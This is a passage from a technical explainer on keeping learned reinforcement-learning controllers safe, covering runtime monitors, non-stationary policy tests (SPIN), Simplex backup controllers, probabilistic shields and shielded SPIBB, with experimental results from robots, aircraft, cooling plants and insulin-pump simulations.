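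*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses the slower method of stopping and retraining. A barrier certificate is a function meant to show that a system will stay within a safe region, and the monitor collects evidence against the certificate during operation. On one system, retraining after the alarms cut the share of unsafe runs from 42.88% to 0.04%. Both figures come from the same starting states, so they are weaker evidence about new situations. Another system had never left its safe region. Its alarms came from a faulty certificate, and retraining the certificate removed them.

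### Forecasting a gradual change

When performance declines gradually, operators may be able to act before an alarm goes off. Suppose the baseline's monthly average has stayed at 0.60 for six months, while the learned policy's has fallen by 0.01 a month, from 0.65 to 0.60. The learned policy's six-month average is 0.625, which still beats the baseline, but if the decline continues at the same rate, its average next month will be 0.59.

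*Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous et al., 2020) chooses policies by forecasting their performance. It estimates how a policy would have performed in each past episode, fits a curve to the estimates and extends it into the future. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan et al., 2020) adds a test for whether to deploy a new policy. Its algorithm, SPIN, forecasts the performance of both the candidate and the existing safe policy. It adopts the candidate only if the lower bound on the candidate's forecast performance is above the upper bound on the safe policy's. Each bound is allowed an error probability of δ/2.

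SPIN computes these bounds with a method called the wild bootstrap:

1. Fit the curve, and record how far each past estimate lies from it.
2. Reverse the sign of each of these errors with probability ½, and add the errors back to the curve.
3. Fit a new curve to the result and make a new forecast.
4. Repeat this many times to see how much the forecast varies by chance.

The method keeps each error with its own episode, so it allows for estimates that are noisier at some times than others. The bounds are approximate and become accurate as data accumulate.

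The table shows how often three methods adopted a policy worse than the safe one in a simulated recommender system whose users' interests changed over time. The permitted rate was 5%.

| Speed of change | SPIN | Test that ignores the change | Forecast without a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 9.4% |
| Slow | 4.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% |
| Medium | 6.4% | 15.3% | 40.2% |
| Fast | 6.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% |

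Ignoring the change was most dangerous when the change was slow, because the ordinary test's intervals stayed narrow and misleading. When the change was fast, the estimates were so noisy that few candidates passed that test. SPIN slightly exceeded the limit at the two higher speeds. It uses approximate bounds and reuses test data from one round to the next.

The ordinary test found larger improvements than SPIN, which uses forecasting, when users' interests stayed the same. Whenever their interests changed, SPIN's average improvement was two to three times the ordinary test's. In a diabetes simulator, the two methods achieved about the same improvement, but only SPIN kept its error rate near 5%.

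SPIN assumes that performance changes smoothly and that the agent's own actions don't cause the change. Strictly, this excludes cases such as wheels that wear faster under one policy than another. It also excludes sudden changes, such as damage to a robot or an upgrade of its sensors, so operators would still need an alarm for those. In *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, Chen, Banerjee and colleagues point to a trade-off between reward and detection in such cases, because the action that earns the most may not reveal a change soonest.

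### Fallback in a working cooling plant

Luo and colleagues' system, BCOOLER, has controlled cooling in real buildings. Its default is the Sequence of Operations, a set of rules that engineers wrote from experience and physics. Every five minutes, BCOOLER samples 100,000 possible settings for the plant and predicts how each would affect energy use and 24 measurements that must stay within limits. It discards settings predicted to break a limit, then usually chooses the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, control returns to the Sequence of Operations if no safe setting remains.

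Luo and colleagues tested BCOOLER for three months at each of two sites, a university and a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. BCOOLER and the default controlled the plant on alternate days. They left out the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's effects could linger, and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand. They report that BCOOLER used 9% less energy than the default at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept within the limits about as often.

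Alternating the policies by day gives the operators current results for both under similar conditions, which a reward monitor can't provide. Neither policy is switched off for long, so a return to BCOOLER wouldn't have to rely on old data. But the plant loses half the savings while the alternation lasts. Running the default only one day in ten would reduce the loss to a tenth of the savings, but a decline would take longer to confirm.

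Both trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, so midsummer savings may be lower. The automatic return responds only to predicted breaches of the limits, not to a loss of energy savings, so a fouled chiller or a drifting sensor could eliminate BCOOLER's savings without triggering it.

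## Shields and backup controllers

BCOOLER gives control back to the Sequence of Operations when it predicts that every available setting would break a limit. Unlike a deployment test, which compares the average scores of two policies, a rule like this checks whether the next action could lead to danger, and BCOOLER's does so without a hypothesis test.

In run-time assurance, a trusted controller overrides a more capable one only when safety requires it. The more capable controller can be a learned policy or a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) introduces the method with the case of a student F-16 pilot who passed out during a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then predicted that it would hit the ground, rolled its wings level and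 pulled it up with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

### Handing over in time

A safety check has to test whether the system can still recover, because it is too late to intervene once the system has broken a safety limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time.

The Simplex architecture uses three parts to keep a system safe. An advanced controller, such as a learned policy, performs well but may be unsafe. A baseline controller is simpler, and engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe if it takes over early enough. A decision module checks each action the advanced controller proposes and chooses which controller acts. The baseline in a deployment test has to do the job well, but Simplex's baseline controller only has to be safe, so "backup controller" is a clearer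 name for it.

The backup controller's recoverable region is the set of states from which it can keep the system safe forever. The decision module allows the learned policy's proposed action if it would keep the system inside this region. Otherwise, the backup controller acts. If the module predicts the next state correctly, a system that starts inside the region never leaves it, however bad the learned policy is.

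*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a small rover whose backup controller brakes. The rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop from speed v with deceleration a. At its top speed of 0.8 meters per second and a deceleration of 1.6 meters per second squared, that is 0.2 meters. The rover must also stay 0.2 meters away from every obstacle, and another 0.01 meters allows for gaps between its sensors. At top speed, the rover is therefore recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 meters away. At half that speed, 0.26 meters is enough.

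### Returning control and retraining

In the original Simplex design, the backup controller stays in charge until a person restores the advanced one. Phan and colleagues make the return automatic. Their rover goes back to the learned policy once it has 0.81 meters of space. Returning at 0.41 meters might make it switch back and forth constantly, so the threshold adds the distance the rover can cover in five time steps. For other systems, the decision module simulates the learned policy for a number of steps and returns control only if the backup would not have to take over again during them.

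While the backup controller is in charge, Neural Simplex also retrains the learned policy. It simulates what the policy would have done and heavily penalizes any action that would have left the recoverable region. The rover needed the backup controller in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs. The researchers then tested the learned policy alone from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it reached its target in 865 runs and proposed an unrecoverable action in 100. After about 71,000 updates, it reached its target in 970 and proposed an unrecoverable action in 8. The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so the experiment shows improvement only on that course.

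Retraining the policy can't weaken the safety guarantee, because the decision module still checks every action. If safety instead depends on a deployment test, each retrained policy needs a new test.

In a separate experiment, Phan and colleagues trained policies to balance a pendulum. When they replaced each unrecoverable action with a safe one and trained only on the replacement, the resulting policies proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. Policies that were penalized for such actions never proposed one. A safety check that corrects mistakes without penalizing them can therefore leave the learner dependent on it.

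In another simulation, a deliberately undertrained policy controlled an insulin pump. The backup controller turned the pump off, because insulin cannot be removed once it has been delivered. It stepped in during 250 of the first 400 runs, but retraining improved the policy enough that the backup was never needed in the other 9,600. Keeping the pump off protects a patient from low blood sugar for a while, but it would be a very poor long-term treatment for type 1 diabetes. A backup controller that is safe for the next few minutes can therefore be useless as the baseline in a deployment test.

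### Checking backup plans during operation

Some good backup controllers are hard to verify in advance, for example because they are neural networks. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the advance proof with a check at every step:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller extends it into a plan that ends somewhere safe, such as a car parked at the side of the road.
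3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the system would stay safe during the plan and forever after, the module stores the plan and carries out its first command.
4. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the last plan it stored.

If the system starts with a safe plan, it always has one, even if both controllers are faulty. The proof requires only that the module never approves an unsafe plan.

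In one case study, simulated F-16s all flew toward the center of a circle. The backup controller used neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft, which the researchers had adapted to larger groups. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

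The checks also made the system less intrusive. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but forced long detours, keeping the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex allowed much more direct routes, with a closest distance of 1,600 feet.

A margin of half a foot is safe only if the simulation matches the real aircraft almost perfectly. In a second case study, with seven robots, Mehmood and colleagues allowed for sensor errors and disturbances by computing every position the robots might reach, which took about two milliseconds. The aircraft are harder to simulate. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so simulating 15 aircraft on one processor would be less than four times faster than real time. If a check doesn't finish in time, the aircraft stay safe by following the stored plan for that step instead of the advanced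 controller.

A backup also has to keep working when the software it backs up fails. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) run the neural network and the safety functions as two isolated systems on one chip, so that a crash or cyberattack in the first can't disable the second. The backup can also take over when the network's output arrives late. They tested the design on a real pendulum and rover, and report that the fallback prevented faults caused by the learned controller.

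### Small risks that add up

A shield checks a reinforcement-learning agent's actions using a model of how actions can lead to bad states. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced the method in 2018. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) explains that the classical shield allows an action only if the agent can still be certain of avoiding every bad state afterward. This shield makes every policy safe and never interferes with a policy that is already safe.

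Safety often cannot be guaranteed. If every street carries a tiny risk of an accident, a classical shield may block most of the robot's actions. Probabilistic shields therefore tolerate some risk. A common type, the δ-shield (this δ is not an error rate), blocks an action if its risk is too much higher than that of the safest action available.

A limit on each step doesn't limit the total. Suppose each shortcut carries a 1% risk of a fall, and the shield allows any action with a risk of up to 1%. A robot that takes 100 shortcuts will fall with probability

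1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To keep the total at 1% over 100 steps, an equal limit for every step would have to be about 0.01%. That limit would block even a single shortcut, although one shortcut alone would be within the total.

The problem also appeared in experiments. In a power-management task, Heck and colleagues tested a δ-shield on an agent that optimized only for reward. The shield allowed all the agent's actions, and the agent reached a bad state 47.9% of the time, while the strictest limit in the experiment was 1%.

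### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

A shield could instead track the risk the robot has already taken. But Heck and colleagues prove that when some risk is acceptable, even a shield with a perfect memory and a perfect model can't always provide both guarantees of the classical shield.

The robot example illustrates their argument. Traffic sends the robot to the north or south gate with equal probability. Each gate has a safe route and a risky route with a 2% chance of a fall, and the permitted risk for the whole delivery is 1%. A policy that takes the risky route at only one gate, whether north or south, has a total risk of ½ × 2% = 1%, so it is safe. A policy that takes the risky route at both gates has a total risk of 2%, which exceeds the limit.

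Now the robot arrives at the north gate and proposes the risky route. Blocking it interferes with the first policy, which was safe. If the shield allows it, the shield must block the risky route at the south gate to keep the total at 1%, which interferes with the second policy. The shield can't distinguish these cases because it observes what the robot does at one gate but not what the robot would have done at the other.

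Designers have to decide which guarantee to weaken. An optimistic shield assumes that the robot would have chosen the safe route at the other gate, so it allows the risky route at both, and the total risk can reach 2%. A pessimistic shield assumes that the robot would have chosen the risky route at the other gate, so it blocks that route at both. Designers can also assign the whole risk allowance to one gate in advance. The shield is then safe, and it couldn't allow any additional policy without becoming unsafe.

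Heck and colleagues build such shields step by step from the actions an agent proposes. In a simulated drone delivery task with a permitted risk of 20%, an agent without a shield reached a bad state 24% of the time. The classical shield allowed only 21% of the agent's actions. A shield built from recorded runs allowed 66%, with a risk of 20%, and one built during operation allowed 54%, with a risk of 16%.

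A shield built during operation can't allow anything new until the current episode ends. If it updated at every step, it could assign the risk allowance to whichever gate the robot was at, north or south, so the total risk would again be 2%.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) offers another solution, which requires the agent to declare how it will divide its remaining risk budget among the possible next states. While the robot could still reach either gate, it might assign 2% to the north gate and nothing to the south. The expected budget is ½ × 2% + ½ × 0 = 1%, so the shield accepts the plan. This shield can be safe and still allow the best safe policy. That doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the shield now receives information about what the agent would do at the other gate.

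*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a risk budget without a model of the environment. A neural network estimates the future risk of each action, and the shield mixes in a safer action when the agent would otherwise exceed its budget. The safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of the network's estimates.

### Models learned from data

Shields need statistics when their models come from data, even though they don't test performance. Suppose the robot has taken a ramp 20 times and never fallen. A model that uses observed frequencies estimates the risk of falling as zero. But if a model has confidence intervals for 1,000 possible transitions, and all of them must hold at once with 95% confidence, the upper bound on this risk is 41%. The bound drops to about 1% after 1,000 safe trips and to 0.05% after 20,000.

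Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compare shields based on observed frequencies with shields that plan for the worst case within such intervals. They used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. With small and moderate samples, the frequency-based shields often missed the required level of safety. The worst-case shields met it, but with lower rewards until more data narrowed the intervals. In one version of Pacman, the smallest samples left the intervals too wide to build any worst-case shield. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to confirm very low failure rates.

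Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, deal with continuous positions and speeds. A Gaussian process is a model that gives each prediction a measure of its own uncertainty, which grows where data are scarce. Before each action, the shield imagines taking it and then following the backup controller for N steps. The model predicts a region for the state at each step, and the shield allows the action only if:

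- every region lies within the safety limits
- the last region lies entirely within a zone where the backup controller can stay indefinitely

Otherwise, the backup controller acts. The risks permitted for individual decisions must add up to no more than the total permitted risk. For example, if the risk is 0.01% at each of 1,000 steps, the total risk is at most 10%.

This guarantee assumes that the designers already have a backup controller and a zone where it is safe, that the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate, and that its errors are close to normally distributed. The calculation also seems to understate the risk, because it sizes each region as if there were only one limit to check at one moment. With four limits and 20 steps, there are 80 chances of a violation, so the risk of one decision could be up to 80 times the stated figure.

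In ten simulated tasks, the method had no safety violations at the end of training. In seven, it had or tied for the highest average reward among the perfectly safe methods. But there were some violations early in training, when a new learner most needs a shield, before the model had enough data. Caution also reduced rewards in some tasks. When the goal was to move a cart at a set speed while balancing a pole, the shielded method scored 31, compared with 152 for a method that was safe 98% of the time.

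A good safety record can mislead. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, never fell, but the shield overrode the learned policy at every step. The robot earned the full reward for staying upright but learned nothing useful about hopping. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that complex robots will need better backup controllers with larger safe zones.

### Adding a shield to SPIBB

SPIBB keeps the baseline's probabilities for actions that are rare in the records, so its results are only as safe as the baseline. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* removes unsafe actions from both policies before SPIBB makes any improvements:

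1. Use the records to compute an interval for the probability of each possible transition.
2. For each action, find the highest probability of failure that these intervals allow if the agent acts as safely as possible afterward. Failure means entering an unsafe state before reaching a target.
3. Block the action if this probability isn't below a threshold θ.
4. Remove blocked actions from the baseline and divide their probability equally among the allowed ones.
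5. Run SPIBB with this shielded baseline, and let it raise the probability of allowed actions only.

In the experiments, the intervals contain all the true transition probabilities with probability at least 90%, and when they do, every allowed action meets the threshold. But the threshold applies to each state separately and doesn't account for risks the agent has already taken. If θ is 20%, a policy could take a 19% risk three times in a row, for a total risk of 47%.

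The researchers tested the method on four benchmarks and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. With small datasets, the shield improved both the average result and the average of the worst ten runs. The gains were largest in Pacman, a maze with about 118,000 states. At every dataset size, the worst runs with the shield were better than the average run without it. With large datasets, the method generally performed about equally with and without the shield.

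The confidence intervals probably contribute little to the shield's benefit on small datasets. With 1,000 possible transitions, ten observations of an action leave a margin of about 70 percentage points on each side of an estimate, and even 1,000 observations leave 7. If no action meets the threshold, the method allows those that come closest, and the guarantee no longer applies. However, the shield also uses a map of unsafe states and possible transitions, which ordinary SPIBB doesn't have. An organization that can provide such a map could therefore benefit from the shield even with few records, but it shouldn't rely on the stated confidence level.

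On Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, the shielded policies from small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

### Falling back when progress stops

A critic-based wrapper is designed to choose between a learned policy and a fallback policy using a critic, the part of a learning program that estimates future reward. The learned policy may act only if the critic's estimate has risen by at least a fixed amount above the highest level at which the policy last acted. Otherwise, the fallback policy acts.

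Suppose the estimate always lies between 0 and 1 and must rise by at least 0.01 each time the learned policy acts. The learned policy can then act only about 100 times before the fallback takes over for good. If the fallback is certain to reach the goal from any state, the combination is too.

The guarantee holds even if the critic is wrong, as long as the critic's estimates have an upper limit. A bad critic only makes the wrapper use the learned policy at the wrong times. The fallback has to meet a stricter requirement, because it must be able to reach the goal from wherever the learned policy leaves the system. No fallback can do this if the robot can fall into a canal. The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens on the way to the goal, so a wrapper that guarantees the parcel will be delivered still needs a shield to keep the robot away from cyclists.

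### Shields compared with deployment tests

| | Deployment test | Shield or backup controller |
|---|---|---|
| What it guarantees | A limited chance of adopting a policy that is no better than the baseline | No visits to listed bad states, or a limited chance of one |
| What it assumes | Future episodes resemble the test episodes | The model of danger is right and the backup works |
| Time scale | Hundreds of episodes or more | A single action |
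| Data it needs | Returns from many episodes | The current state and a model, which may come from engineers or from recorded transitions |
| What it misses | Rare disasters that barely change the average | Poor performance, and dangers missing from the model |

Suppose the robot's learned policy hits a cyclist once in 2,000 deliveries, and a delivery with a collision scores 0, like any other failure. These collisions lower the average score by only about 0.0003, and there is a 73% chance that none will occur in the 619 deliveries the learned policy makes during the test. The policy could easily pass the test, while a shield that recognizes cyclists could stop each collision.

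Worn wheels, by contrast, lower the learned policy's average performance without making any single action dangerous. A shield would never intervene, so the operators would have to rely on a performance alarm.

### Using both

Operators who put a shield around the robot's learned policy should test the two together against the baseline, because the shield changes what the robot does. If overrides make deliveries slower, a policy that scores 0.65 alone might score only 0.59 with the shield, below the baseline's 0.60.

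Off-policy evaluation needs the same correction. In the earlier choice between the road and the park, a shield that blocks the park makes the shielded policy take the road every time. The weight of a road trip rises from 1.8 to 2, and that of a park trip falls from 0.2 to 0. When the shielded policy makes new deliveries, the records must show the action the robot took, not the one the learned policy proposed, or later estimates will be wrong.

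A shield also makes it safer to collect data for the test, since the 619 deliveries under an untried policy carry less risk if a backup controller can brake in time. But the operators should count how often the backup controller overrides the policy, because if it overrides nearly every action, as in Hopper, the test mostly measures the backup controller's performance.

The chance that at least one of the two methods fails can be as high as the sum of their error rates. If the test has a 5% chance of a false deployment and the shield's model has a 5% chance of being wrong, that sum is 10%.

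After deployment, the robot can use two fallbacks. When the shield predicts a collision, the backup controller brakes, and the learned policy can continue once there is enough space. When a performance alarm shows that average scores have dropped, the baseline takes over all deliveries until the operators have evidence that the learned policy is better again. The shield should stay on during that time, because a baseline with a good average score can still hit a cyclist.
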